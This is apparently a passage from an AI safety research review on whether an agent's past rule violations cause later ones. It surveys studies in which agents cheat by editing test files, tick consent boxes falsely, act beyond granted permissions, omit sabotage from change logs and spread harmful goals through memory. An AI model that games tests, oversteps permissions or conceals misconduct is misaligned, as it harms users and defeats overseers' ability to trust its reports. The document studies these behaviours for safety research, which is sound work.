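**Copying** means that the agent repeats an action because a similar one appears in its history, whether or not the earlier action broke a rule. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence. They studied attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. When a model wrote the tenth token of a reply, for example, it gave unusual weight to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. Across eight agent environments, Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 on average when given its whole history and 64.9 when given only the last six rounds. In a maze, the scores were 39 and 74.

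A shorter history removes distractions as well as examples to copy, so the scores alone don't prove that the models were imitating. But Wan and colleagues also trained models to prefer the actions they chose with a short history. After this training, attention to matching positions fell more than attention to earlier replies in general, and performance improved on average, though these results are not about violations.

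**Inference about the rule** means that the agent treats its earlier violation as evidence about the rule. It sees in its history that it rewrote a test and nobody objected, so perhaps nobody enforces the rule or the rule doesn't cover this kind of test. Suppose the initial chance that nobody enforces the rule is 20%, and that violating an enforced rule draws an objection 80% of the time. After a violation without an objection, the chance that nobody enforces the rule rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 56%.

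Models infer rules from conduct, though often badly. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer had to learn a community's one enforced rule, such as using a smiley face, while individual members had harmless habits, such as writing in lower case. Even when the newcomer's description included the rule, it did not distinguish the rule from the habits. *NormGym* (2026) describes a model that saw other agents make 173 moves that contradicted its belief about a rule, but revised that belief only after committing a violation itself. If an agent's own experience affects its beliefs this much, an unpunished violation of its own might be especially persuasive.

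**Inference about the agent** can arise because language models learn to predict text by many authors, some more careless than others. A violation early in a text is therefore a sign of more to come. Suppose 5% of the agents in such text are careless and break a rule at 30% of steps, while the others do so at 1%. After one violation, the chance that the text describes a careless agent rises from 5% to 61%, and the predicted violation rate at the next step is 19%, compared with 2% after a compliant step.

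In the 1,000 imaginary runs, the same arithmetic made violations cluster even though earlier ones did not cause later ones. But a language model acts on its predictions, so an inserted violation could lead it to behave as a careless agent would. Differences among the people who wrote the training text would then produce state dependence in the agent, meaning that one violation would make later ones more likely.

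**A demand for consistency** leads the agent to continue the misconduct because it interprets that as its task. The demand can be explicit, like the sentence in Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios, or implied, as when a prompt lists several answers of one kind and leaves a space for the next.

**Correction** would lower the later violation rate. A visible violation may draw the agent's attention to the rule or give it something to put right. In Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios, the agent had two safe options. It could report the misconduct and stop (scored −10) or pause and ask for a review (scored −6). Under the neutral instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 never chose harm and averaged −9.88, so it must have reported and stopped in 97 of the 100 scenarios. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 74. Without an all-safe history for comparison, we can't tell from these choices whether the earlier misconduct made either model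 more careful.

An earlier violation may influence the agent in more than one way at once. If copying raised the later violation rate by 8 percentage points and correction lowered it by 8, the two would cancel out and the carryover effect would be zero.

### What each cause predicts

Each cell below gives the expected change in the later violation rate compared with a matched control. In the fourth column of predictions, the history attributes the earlier act to another agent. In the last column, the operator restates the rule in both arms before the agent acts again.

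| Cause | Repeat of the same act | Breach of an unrelated rule | More serious breach | Earlier act by another agent | Rule restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Large rise | No change | Little change | Smaller rise | Rise remains |
| Rule seems unenforced | Rise | Rise if all enforcement seems lax | Smaller rise | Similar rise | Rise mostly remains |
| Rule seems not to apply | Rise | No change | Smaller rise | Similar rise | Rise shrinks |
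| Agent seems careless | Rise | Rise | Rise | Little or no rise | Rise mostly remains |
| Demand for consistency | Rise | Rise if the demand seems broad | Rise if the history was getting worse | Little rise unless told to follow that agent | Rise shrinks if the rule takes priority |
| Correction | Fall | Smaller fall | Fall | Smaller fall | Smaller fall |

Some of these predictions depend on assumptions beyond the definitions. An operator who tolerates edited tests may still punish someone for deleting customer records, so apparent lack of enforcement should encourage serious breaches less than minor ones. Restating the rule reminds the agent that the rule exists but doesn't show that anyone checks. It may also remind the agent in the compliant arm, in which case a visible violation would add less and correction would have a smaller effect.

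The most useful test of whether the earlier violation changed what sort of agent the model acts as is whether it later breaks an unrelated rule, because copying the violation would not make that more likely. Attributing the violation to another agent helps separate conclusions about the rule from conclusions about the agent. If a colleague rewrites a test and nobody objects, that is as much evidence about enforcement as if the agent had rewritten it, but little evidence about how careful the agent is.

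### Spread to unrelated questions

Most evidence on how far misconduct spreads comes from studies of emergent misalignment in question answering. Researchers first found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Afonin and colleagues (2025) then found that putting examples of such behaviour in the prompt can have the same effect without training. They attributed this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and telling models to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

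A prompt of this kind both contains harmful text and invites the model to continue it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated these two features. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight answers that gave either risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The same answers were presented either as examples of an assistant's replies, followed by a space for the next reply, or as excerpts from documents. The model then answered 64 other questions, and a second model judged whether each answer was misaligned.

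For both kinds of advice, Gemini gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time after the documents and about 30 percentage points more often after the examples. Some of the 64 questions were close to the subject of the advice, but 35 had nothing to do with money, danger, illegality or medical safety. On those 35, 29% of Gemini's answers were misaligned after the financial examples, compared with 1% after the documents. In one case, Gemini advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their social support to force themselves to adapt.

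The effect depended mainly on asking the model to continue in the same style. When the researchers presented the financial answers as a log of an assistant's earlier responses, 3.9% of Gemini's answers were misaligned. Adding the request to continue raised this to 52.3%. The same request raised the rate for documents from zero to 68%. With safe answers of matching length, the request produced no misaligned answers.

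The condition closest to an inserted violation used a real chat history, in which the harmful answers appeared as the model's own earlier turns. Without a request to continue, the misalignment rate was at most 4.8% for both Gemini and Grok 4.1. With the request, Gemini's rate rose by about 45 percentage points, whether the answers appeared in its own turns or in a tool's output. Grok's rate with the request reached 35% for the financial answers and 19% for the sports answers when they appeared in its own turns, but stayed below 2% when they came from a tool.

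These results support the explanation based on a demand for consistency and weaken the idea that models readily infer what sort of agent they are from their past conduct. Eight reckless answers had little effect until someone asked for more answers like them, even though they should be strong evidence that the assistant is reckless. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction following would also produce this pattern.

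Spread also varied between models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between examples and documents, and a set of open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent difference even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often. More misconduct in the context isn't always followed by more misconduct, although refusing to imitate harmful advice is not quite the same as correcting one's own violation.

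In Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios, Gemini often chose harm even without the consistency sentence, whereas here it rarely gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions unless asked to continue. So it may continue a course of misconduct more readily than it starts a new one. But the tasks were very different, and the history may have had little effect on the harmful choices. Giving financial advice breaks no stated rule, so even the high rates of spread don't show that an agent would go from rewriting tests to breaking an unrelated instruction.

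### When another agent breaks the rule

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) ran a randomised experiment to test how another agent's violation influences an agent. Agents worked in teams of three, all from the same model. Each agent had its own programming task, and the team shared a chat. In every task, one of the five tests contradicted the instructions. For example, one test expected 1900 to be a leap year, but the instructions followed the Gregorian rule, under which it isn't. An agent could pass all five tests only by cheating, either by editing the test file or by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected for that one case.

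After all three agents had run the tests, a scripted fourth member either wrote that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", wrote that it had reported the faulty test and left it failing, or said nothing. The experiment covered seven models and 1,260 agents, with a third of the agents in each condition.

| Fourth member | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Admitted cheating | 66.2% |
| Said nothing | 62.9% |
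| Reported the faulty test | 55.7% |

The message admitting to cheating raised the cheating rate by only 3.3 percentage points, while the honest message lowered it by 7.2. These figures are averages across models, and the messages affected only models that did not already consistently cheat or consistently avoid cheating. In an earlier study by the same team, two of the seven models never cheated and one always did. Such differences between models presumably explain why the reported odds ratio for the cheating message is 1.96, when the overall percentages alone would give 1.16.

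The message contained both an example to copy and a claim about what was normal, so the experiment can't separate copying from inference about the rule. The agents' explanations suggest that the claim had some influence. After the cheating message, 13.7% of the agents that cheated (about 38) claimed that cheating was normal, compared with 3.4% (about 9) when the fourth member said nothing. The cheating message produced only about 14 more cheaters, so even if all of them had made the claim, they would not account for the whole difference. Some agents may have repeated the phrase to justify something they would have done anyway.

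The experiment also gives weak evidence against the idea that agents respond to enforcement. Ozer and colleagues forbade the agents to discuss their tasks, and told half of the teams that a human auditor read the chat. If agents broke this rule because they thought nobody enforced it, hearing about the auditor should have made them more careful. Instead, forbidden discussion doubled. The evidence is weak because agents may have treated the auditor as someone to whom they should explain a faulty test.

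The honest message broke the same rule by discussing a task, yet cheating fell. So breaking one rule didn't make the agents careless about another, at least when the breach set an honest example.

### What the agent studies support

Experiments on agents, mainly those by Tian and colleagues, give the most support to copying and the belief that a rule doesn't apply. Replacing the agent's earlier action with a skip made the agent more likely to skip the restricted item too, as expected if it copies its earlier actions. None of the team's experiments can show an effect of carelessness, because the earlier actions were correct.

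The effect was also narrow. Tian and colleagues compared the look-alike with an item that the agent could release under an exception to a different rule. In some models, this other exception raised violations by less than half as much as the look-alike, or lowered them. In new tasks where agents sent contracts out for signature, the look-alike had no clear effect in any of the seven models tested. If the agents had become more willing to act on restricted items in general, the effect should have been broader.

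It is harder to say whether the agents copied the action or drew a conclusion about the rule. Most judged the restricted item to be allowed, which fits a mistaken conclusion. But in the two smaller Qwen models, internal activity still clearly distinguished the restricted item from an ordinary one after the look-alike, so these models had detected the sign of a restriction. Restating the rule removed only 16% of the look-alike's effect on the log-probability of a violation in Qwen3.8-27B (interval −11% to 34%). The agents may have accepted the rule but assumed that the earlier item's approval also covered the new one.

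The refund amounts provide a further test because the restricted refund was always $2,400, while the refund the agent had correctly approved earlier varied. If the agent inferred a spending limit from its own approvals, it should be at least as willing to approve $2,400 after approving $8,000 as after approving $3,000. If it instead copied how it had treated similar items, earlier amounts close to $2,400 should influence it most.

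| Model | No earlier large refund | $210 | $2,150 | $3,000 | $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 14% | 56% | 55% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1% | 13% | 29% | 38% | 57% |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 3% | 10% | 58% | 67% | 40% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 0% | 1% | 6% | 38% | 6% |

The Qwen models' violation rates are consistent with inferring a limit, while the Nemotron models' rates are consistent with copying by similarity. The evidence for this difference is only suggestive, because each figure comes from 96 runs of only 24 groups of queues. The difference did not appear when the models approved timesheets, but the largest earlier value in that task was only 19% above the restricted one.

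The agent studies don't test whether an agent concludes from its own unpunished violation that nobody enforces a rule. Such a test would need to vary whether someone objects after the inserted violation. In Menon and colleagues' investment simulation, the praise for drifting could have suggested that the rule no longer mattered, but the researchers didn't test whether the drift continued without the praise.

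Results are mixed on whether an earlier act by someone else affects what the agent does. Attributing the handling of the look-alike to another party usually removed most of its effect, which fits the agent copying its own earlier behavior better than it drawing a conclusion about the rule. The small average effect that Ozer and colleagues found is also consistent with copying, but they had no arm in which the agent itself had cheated earlier.

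Evidence on more serious breaches is also hard to interpret. Some of the models Rodríguez Salgado tested did escalate when told to be consistent, but the worst option often hid the earlier misconduct. In one scenario, after suppressing warning labels on posts, eight of the 17 models chose to leave this out of the change log. They could have been concealing the suppression without being generally willing to do worse things.

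These experiments don't insert a breach of one rule and then offer a chance to break an unrelated one, so whether an agent infers from an earlier violation what sort of agent is acting remains largely untested. A researcher could test this by inserting either a forbidden or a permitted rewrite of the first test into the invoicing agent's history, then having the agent handle customer data that it must not send outside the company. If the agent sent the data more often after the forbidden rewrite, copying could not explain the difference.

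Agents sometimes seem to notice their violations. In one of Tian and colleagues' runs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B approved a restricted timesheet, then noted that the record lacked the exception attached to the earlier one and that the approval might have been incorrect. It is unknown whether noticing lowers the later violation rate, because most of these experiments use rules that agents seldom break after a compliant history. Ozer and colleagues' programming tasks would test this better, since most agents cheated even when the fourth member said nothing. An experiment could give some agents a history of cheating on one such task and others a history of reporting the faulty test, to see whether an agent's own violation makes it more careful on the next task.

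## How much of the clustering in real agent runs the effect could explain

A large effect in an experiment may explain only a few of the violations that agents commit on their own. An agent has to commit a first violation before that violation can cause others, and some agents almost never do. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage from the history it was given in 7% of cases but never started any, so its own runs in those tests contained no sabotage that could lead to more. For the experiment to apply to real runs, the inserted violation must also resemble the ones that agents commit. Three harmful actions of increasing severity, as in Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios, may influence a model far more than one edited test file would. Finally, the effect has to last well beyond the next step to influence most of a long run.

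### Fifty steps at a 2% hazard

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and has a 2% chance of breaking a rule at each step until its first violation. If violations don't affect one another, the chance stays at 2% afterward, and the agent averages 50 × 0.02 = 1 violation per run.

Now suppose that a violation raises the hazard to 10%, but only for the next step. If pₜ is the chance of a violation at step t, then

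pₜ₊₁ = 0.02 + 0.08 pₜ

This settles almost at once at 0.02/0.92, or 2.17%, and the agent commits about 1.09 violations per run.

If the hazard instead stays at 10% until the end of the run, it depends only on whether the agent has already broken a rule. The chance that the agent has broken no rule before step t is 0.98^(t−1), so the average hazard at that step is 0.10 − 0.08 × 0.98^(t−1). Over 50 steps, the expected number of violations is 5 − 4 × (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), or about 2.46.

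| How long a violation keeps the hazard at 10% | Violations per run | Share due to earlier violations |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 step | 1.09 | 8% |
| 5 steps | 1.45 | 31% |
| 10 steps | 1.88 | 47% |
| Rest of the run | 2.46 | 59% |

In the rows for five and ten steps, each new violation restarts the count.

How long the carryover effect lasts matters more here than its immediate size. An experiment that measured only the next step would show the same 8-percentage-point effect in every row but the first, but the share of violations that this effect explains ranges from 8% to 59%. An effect lasting one step would have to raise the hazard to about 63% to produce as many violations as a lasting 10% hazard.

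The share of runs with at least one violation is 64% in every row, because the first violation always happens at the base hazard. An operator who records only whether a run contained a violation would miss the effect.

A lower base hazard reduces the number of violations but not the share that carryover explains. At a base hazard of 0.1% per step, an agent commits on average 0.05 violations per run without carryover, and 0.17 if the first violation raises the hazard to 10% for the rest of the run. In the second case, about 70% of the violations are due to earlier ones.

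Few experiments measure how long the effect lasts, so its duration after a real violation is mostly unknown. Rodríguez Salgado recorded only one choice per history. Menon and colleagues followed their agents for ten steps, but the drift they measured included the inherited portfolio. In Tian and colleagues' queues, the effect was no weaker eight items later, which suggests that it can last, but the earlier action was permitted, not a violation.

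### The same task, run three times

Some evidence on heterogeneity comes from giving a model the same task repeatedly. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) turned 47 real cases of patient advocacy into simulated worlds. In one, the agent has to get a patient a new walker by finding out which insurer pays, obtaining a prescription and placing the order. It also needs the patient's consent before it shares any records. A program checks whether each action is permitted when the agent takes it. The researchers ran each of 14 models three times in every world, for 1,974 runs in total.

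Of the 658 model-world pairs, 256 had at least one permission incident, in which the agent acted without a permission it needed. Of those 256 pairs, 68% had incidents in at least two of their three runs. If every pair had the same chance of an incident in each run, and 256 pairs still had at least one, only about 16% of those 256 would have had incidents in more than one run.

Separate runs share no history, so an incident in one can't have caused an incident in another. Repetition across runs must therefore come from the model, the world or the combination of the two. This repetition is strong evidence of heterogeneity, but it doesn't show whether violations within a single run affect one another.

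Permission incidents do cluster within runs. The researchers counted 1,365 of them, and the 68% figure implies that between 430 and 600 runs had at least one, an average of two or three per affected run. Differences between worlds could explain this, and so could the way the program counts incidents. If an agent never obtains consent to contact a clinic, the program may count a new incident each time the agent sends the clinic the patient's details.

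One run by Claude Opus 5 shows how hard it is to tell from a log whether one violation caused another. The patient wanted a mobility scooter and, at step 26, allowed the agent to contact his primary care office. At step 34 the agent ticked a box on the consent form stating that he had reviewed when the authorisation would end, though it had never asked him. At step 65 it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic that he had not authorised. The false entry may have made the booking more likely. But the agent justified the booking by citing his consent for the primary care office, so that consent is at least as plausible a cause. Tian and colleagues found permissions being applied too broadly in the same way in their queues, without any earlier violation.

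The false entry itself says little about that particular run, because all 16 runs that reached every required outcome in this world contained it.

A lasting effect would have plenty of time to influence later steps. Among runs that reached all the required outcomes, the first permission incident came a median of 42% of the way through. Completed runs that broke a rule were also longer, at 80 steps compared with 56 for those that didn't. It is unclear why, because longer runs offer more chances to break a rule, but a violation may also create extra work.

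### Changing the conditions at the start

Vasudevan and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent starts with better information. They gave two models a route through each world that a program had already verified as safe. The researchers' counts for each round of runs show how often completed runs broke a rule:

| Model | Without the route | With the route |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 12 of 54 (22%) | 8 of 137 (6%) |
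| Muse Spark 1.2 | 12 of 74 (16%) | 1 of 138 (1%) |

The comparison is imperfect because the models completed many more worlds with the route, but those extra worlds were probably harder, which should have made violations more common. So what an agent knows at the start strongly affects its hazard. The result doesn't rule out carryover, because preventing a first violation would also prevent any later ones it would have caused.

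An operator's instructions can also raise the hazard of a whole run. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) describes tasks that an agent can't complete without breaking a documented rule. Software that pushed agents to persist raised the violation rate in every model. *Unfinished-Bench* includes 439 cases in which an agent broke a rule when told to persist but not otherwise. In half of them, the agent did so before the software had sent any reminder to keep going, so the starting instructions were enough. With the software, the violation rate was 65.3% when the user delegated the work and 41.7% when the user asked questions. Pooled logs from both kinds of user would therefore show clustering even without carryover.

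### When the agent loses the rule

The hazard can also change partway through a run because the agent's history changes. Long runs outgrow the amount of text a model can read, so many agents use compaction, in which the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary alone. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents that had to rebuild a command-line program from scratch. The rules prohibited copying the original, accessing the internet, and deriving the new program from the old one. These rules appeared only in the first message, so an agent lost any rule that its summary left out.

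In most of the runs where the agent broke a rule, the researchers found the first violation and checked whether the latest summary still contained that rule.

| Runs whose first violation came | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any summary | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| After a summary without the rule | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| After a summary with the rule | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 1 |

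Losing the rules can't explain most of Opus 4.6's first violations, because those happened before the rules were lost, typically within the first 30 or so steps of a run of about 1,400. A violation that early leaves almost the whole run in which it could cause more, but the table covers only first violations, so it doesn't show whether others followed.

The two GPT models' runs fit the opposite order, in which the agent loses the rule and then breaks it. But their summaries dropped rules nearly all the time (GPT-5.3-Codex left out all three in 80% of its summaries), so most violations would have followed a summary without the rule in any case. A fairer comparison is limited to runs with no violations before the first summary and counts each rule separately after each summary. In those runs, agents broke 0.6% of the rules missing from the summary (23 of 3,940) and 0.3% of those still in it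 (3 of 1,040). With so few violations, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33), and Salle and colleagues don't claim that losing a rule causes violations. They also point out that violations could cause the omissions, since an agent that is already cheating has little reason to restate the rule.

If losing a rule does raise the hazard, violations would cluster late in a run even without carryover.

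Compaction could also weaken carryover, because a summary may omit both the rule and the violation. Salle and colleagues checked the summaries for the rules but not for mentions of earlier violations. An experiment could vary both by restoring the rule to a random half of the summaries and independently deleting any mention of the violation from a random half. If the agent keeps breaking rules when the summary contains no trace of the violation or its results, the record of that violation can't be the reason.

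### Histories that agents inherit

An agent that never commits a first violation can still inherit one when it takes over another agent's work, continues from a summary or reads notes from an earlier session. The effect of an inserted violation is therefore directly relevant to systems where agents do this.

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had models take over sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on tests or written a false record. The pass rate of the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 97% to 81% when the weaker model had cheated. Gemini 4 Argon scored 98% on these takeover tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64%, and the small open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 7%.

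The study scores each model only on tasks that it can complete alone, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain the drop. But a good teammate in these tasks has to check the inherited work, repair it and tell the team. A model can therefore fail without cheating again, by leaving the old cheating in place. Some of Menon and colleagues' investment agents similarly left the wrong stocks in the fund.

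With stored memory, the effect could last for weeks rather than steps. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that save notes from one task and retrieve them in later ones. They first showed why counting violations over time is misleading. An email assistant with memory worked through 1,867 messages from an employee of Enron, the energy company, in the period before its collapse. Its violations accumulated, but so did those of an assistant without memory, as the volume of email surged and its subjects grew more sensitive.

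To remove this trend, the researchers saved the memory after different amounts of work and gave every saved version the same requests. They also ran each request without memory. The rate of violations they could trace to memory rose as work accumulated. But the stored material was ordinary work, such as one patient's details that later appeared in a reply to another patient, so memory can evidently make an agent less safe even when it contains no violation.

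In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) prompted one agent to hold a harmful goal. They found that a goal it saved to memory could survive 100 sessions of unrelated work and still influence an agent that had no such prompt. The later agent was following a note about what to do, which is different from being influenced by a record of what an earlier agent did.

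Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* predicts that the risk will grow as developers let agents retain more from one task to the next, through shared context, persistent memory and continual learning. UK AISI's published sabotage tests cover only one of these routes, misconduct in the agent's own history. No published results seem to compare this route yet with summaries, stored memory, shared code or messages from other agents. Such a comparison would need a clean version of each summary or note as a control.

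### Estimating both shares in one experiment

None of these studies can divide the clustering in real runs between carryover and heterogeneity. *BABA-Bench* repeats each scenario but has no branches, while most insertion experiments have branches but start from histories that the agent did not produce. One experiment could combine the two:

1. Run each scenario many times without editing anything, and save the history and environment before every step.
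2. Where an agent breaks a rule for the first time, return to the saved state and sample that step again until the agent takes a compliant one.
3. Execute each version of the step in its own copy of the environment, then continue from both many times, to the end of the task.
4. Compare the later violations with those in runs that were still clean at the same step.

Using the agent's own first violation avoids the recognition problem. In the invented results below, each row gives the number of violations from the next step to the end of the run.

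| Runs | Later violations per run |
|---|---|
| Broke the rule at this step | 3.0 |
| The same runs, with a compliant step instead | 1.8 |
| Other runs of the same scenarios, still clean | 1.6 |
| Clean runs across all scenarios | 0.8 |

Runs with a violation go on to have 2.2 more violations than the average clean run. The first violation causes 1.2 of these (55%), and differences between scenarios account for 0.8. The remaining 0.2 comes from other events in those runs, such as a confusing error message or a summary that dropped a rule. An analyst with only the first and last rows would see strong clustering but couldn't tell how much each cause contributed.

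The 1.2 figure includes violations that the first one caused indirectly, through other violations. To measure how long the first violation's direct effect lasts, a researcher could replace any later violation with a compliant step as the run continues. At 1, 5, 10 and 25 steps after the branch, the researcher would copy the run and present the copy with the same temptation, such as another failing test. The researcher would then discard the copy, much as Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave fixed requests to saved memories without storing the results. The difference in violation rates between the arms at each distance would show how the effect fades.

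The researcher should count distinct breaches as well as individual actions. Otherwise, one missing consent form could produce a dozen violations in one arm and make the effect look much larger than it is.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A run in *BABA-Bench* cost between $0.20 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $5.46 with Claude Opus 5. An experiment with 50 runs of each of 40 scenarios and another 2,000 continuations would therefore cost about $800 to $22,000, if all 4,000 runs were of similar length to those in *BABA-Bench*. Resampling the steps and testing the agents at several distances would cost more.

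The harder problem is finding scenarios where agents sometimes break the rule and sometimes don't. In the mobility scooter world, every run that reached the required outcomes contained the same false entry, so finding a compliant version of that step might take very many samples. The estimate would apply only to scenarios where agents do both, and these may not be the ones where carryover is strongest.
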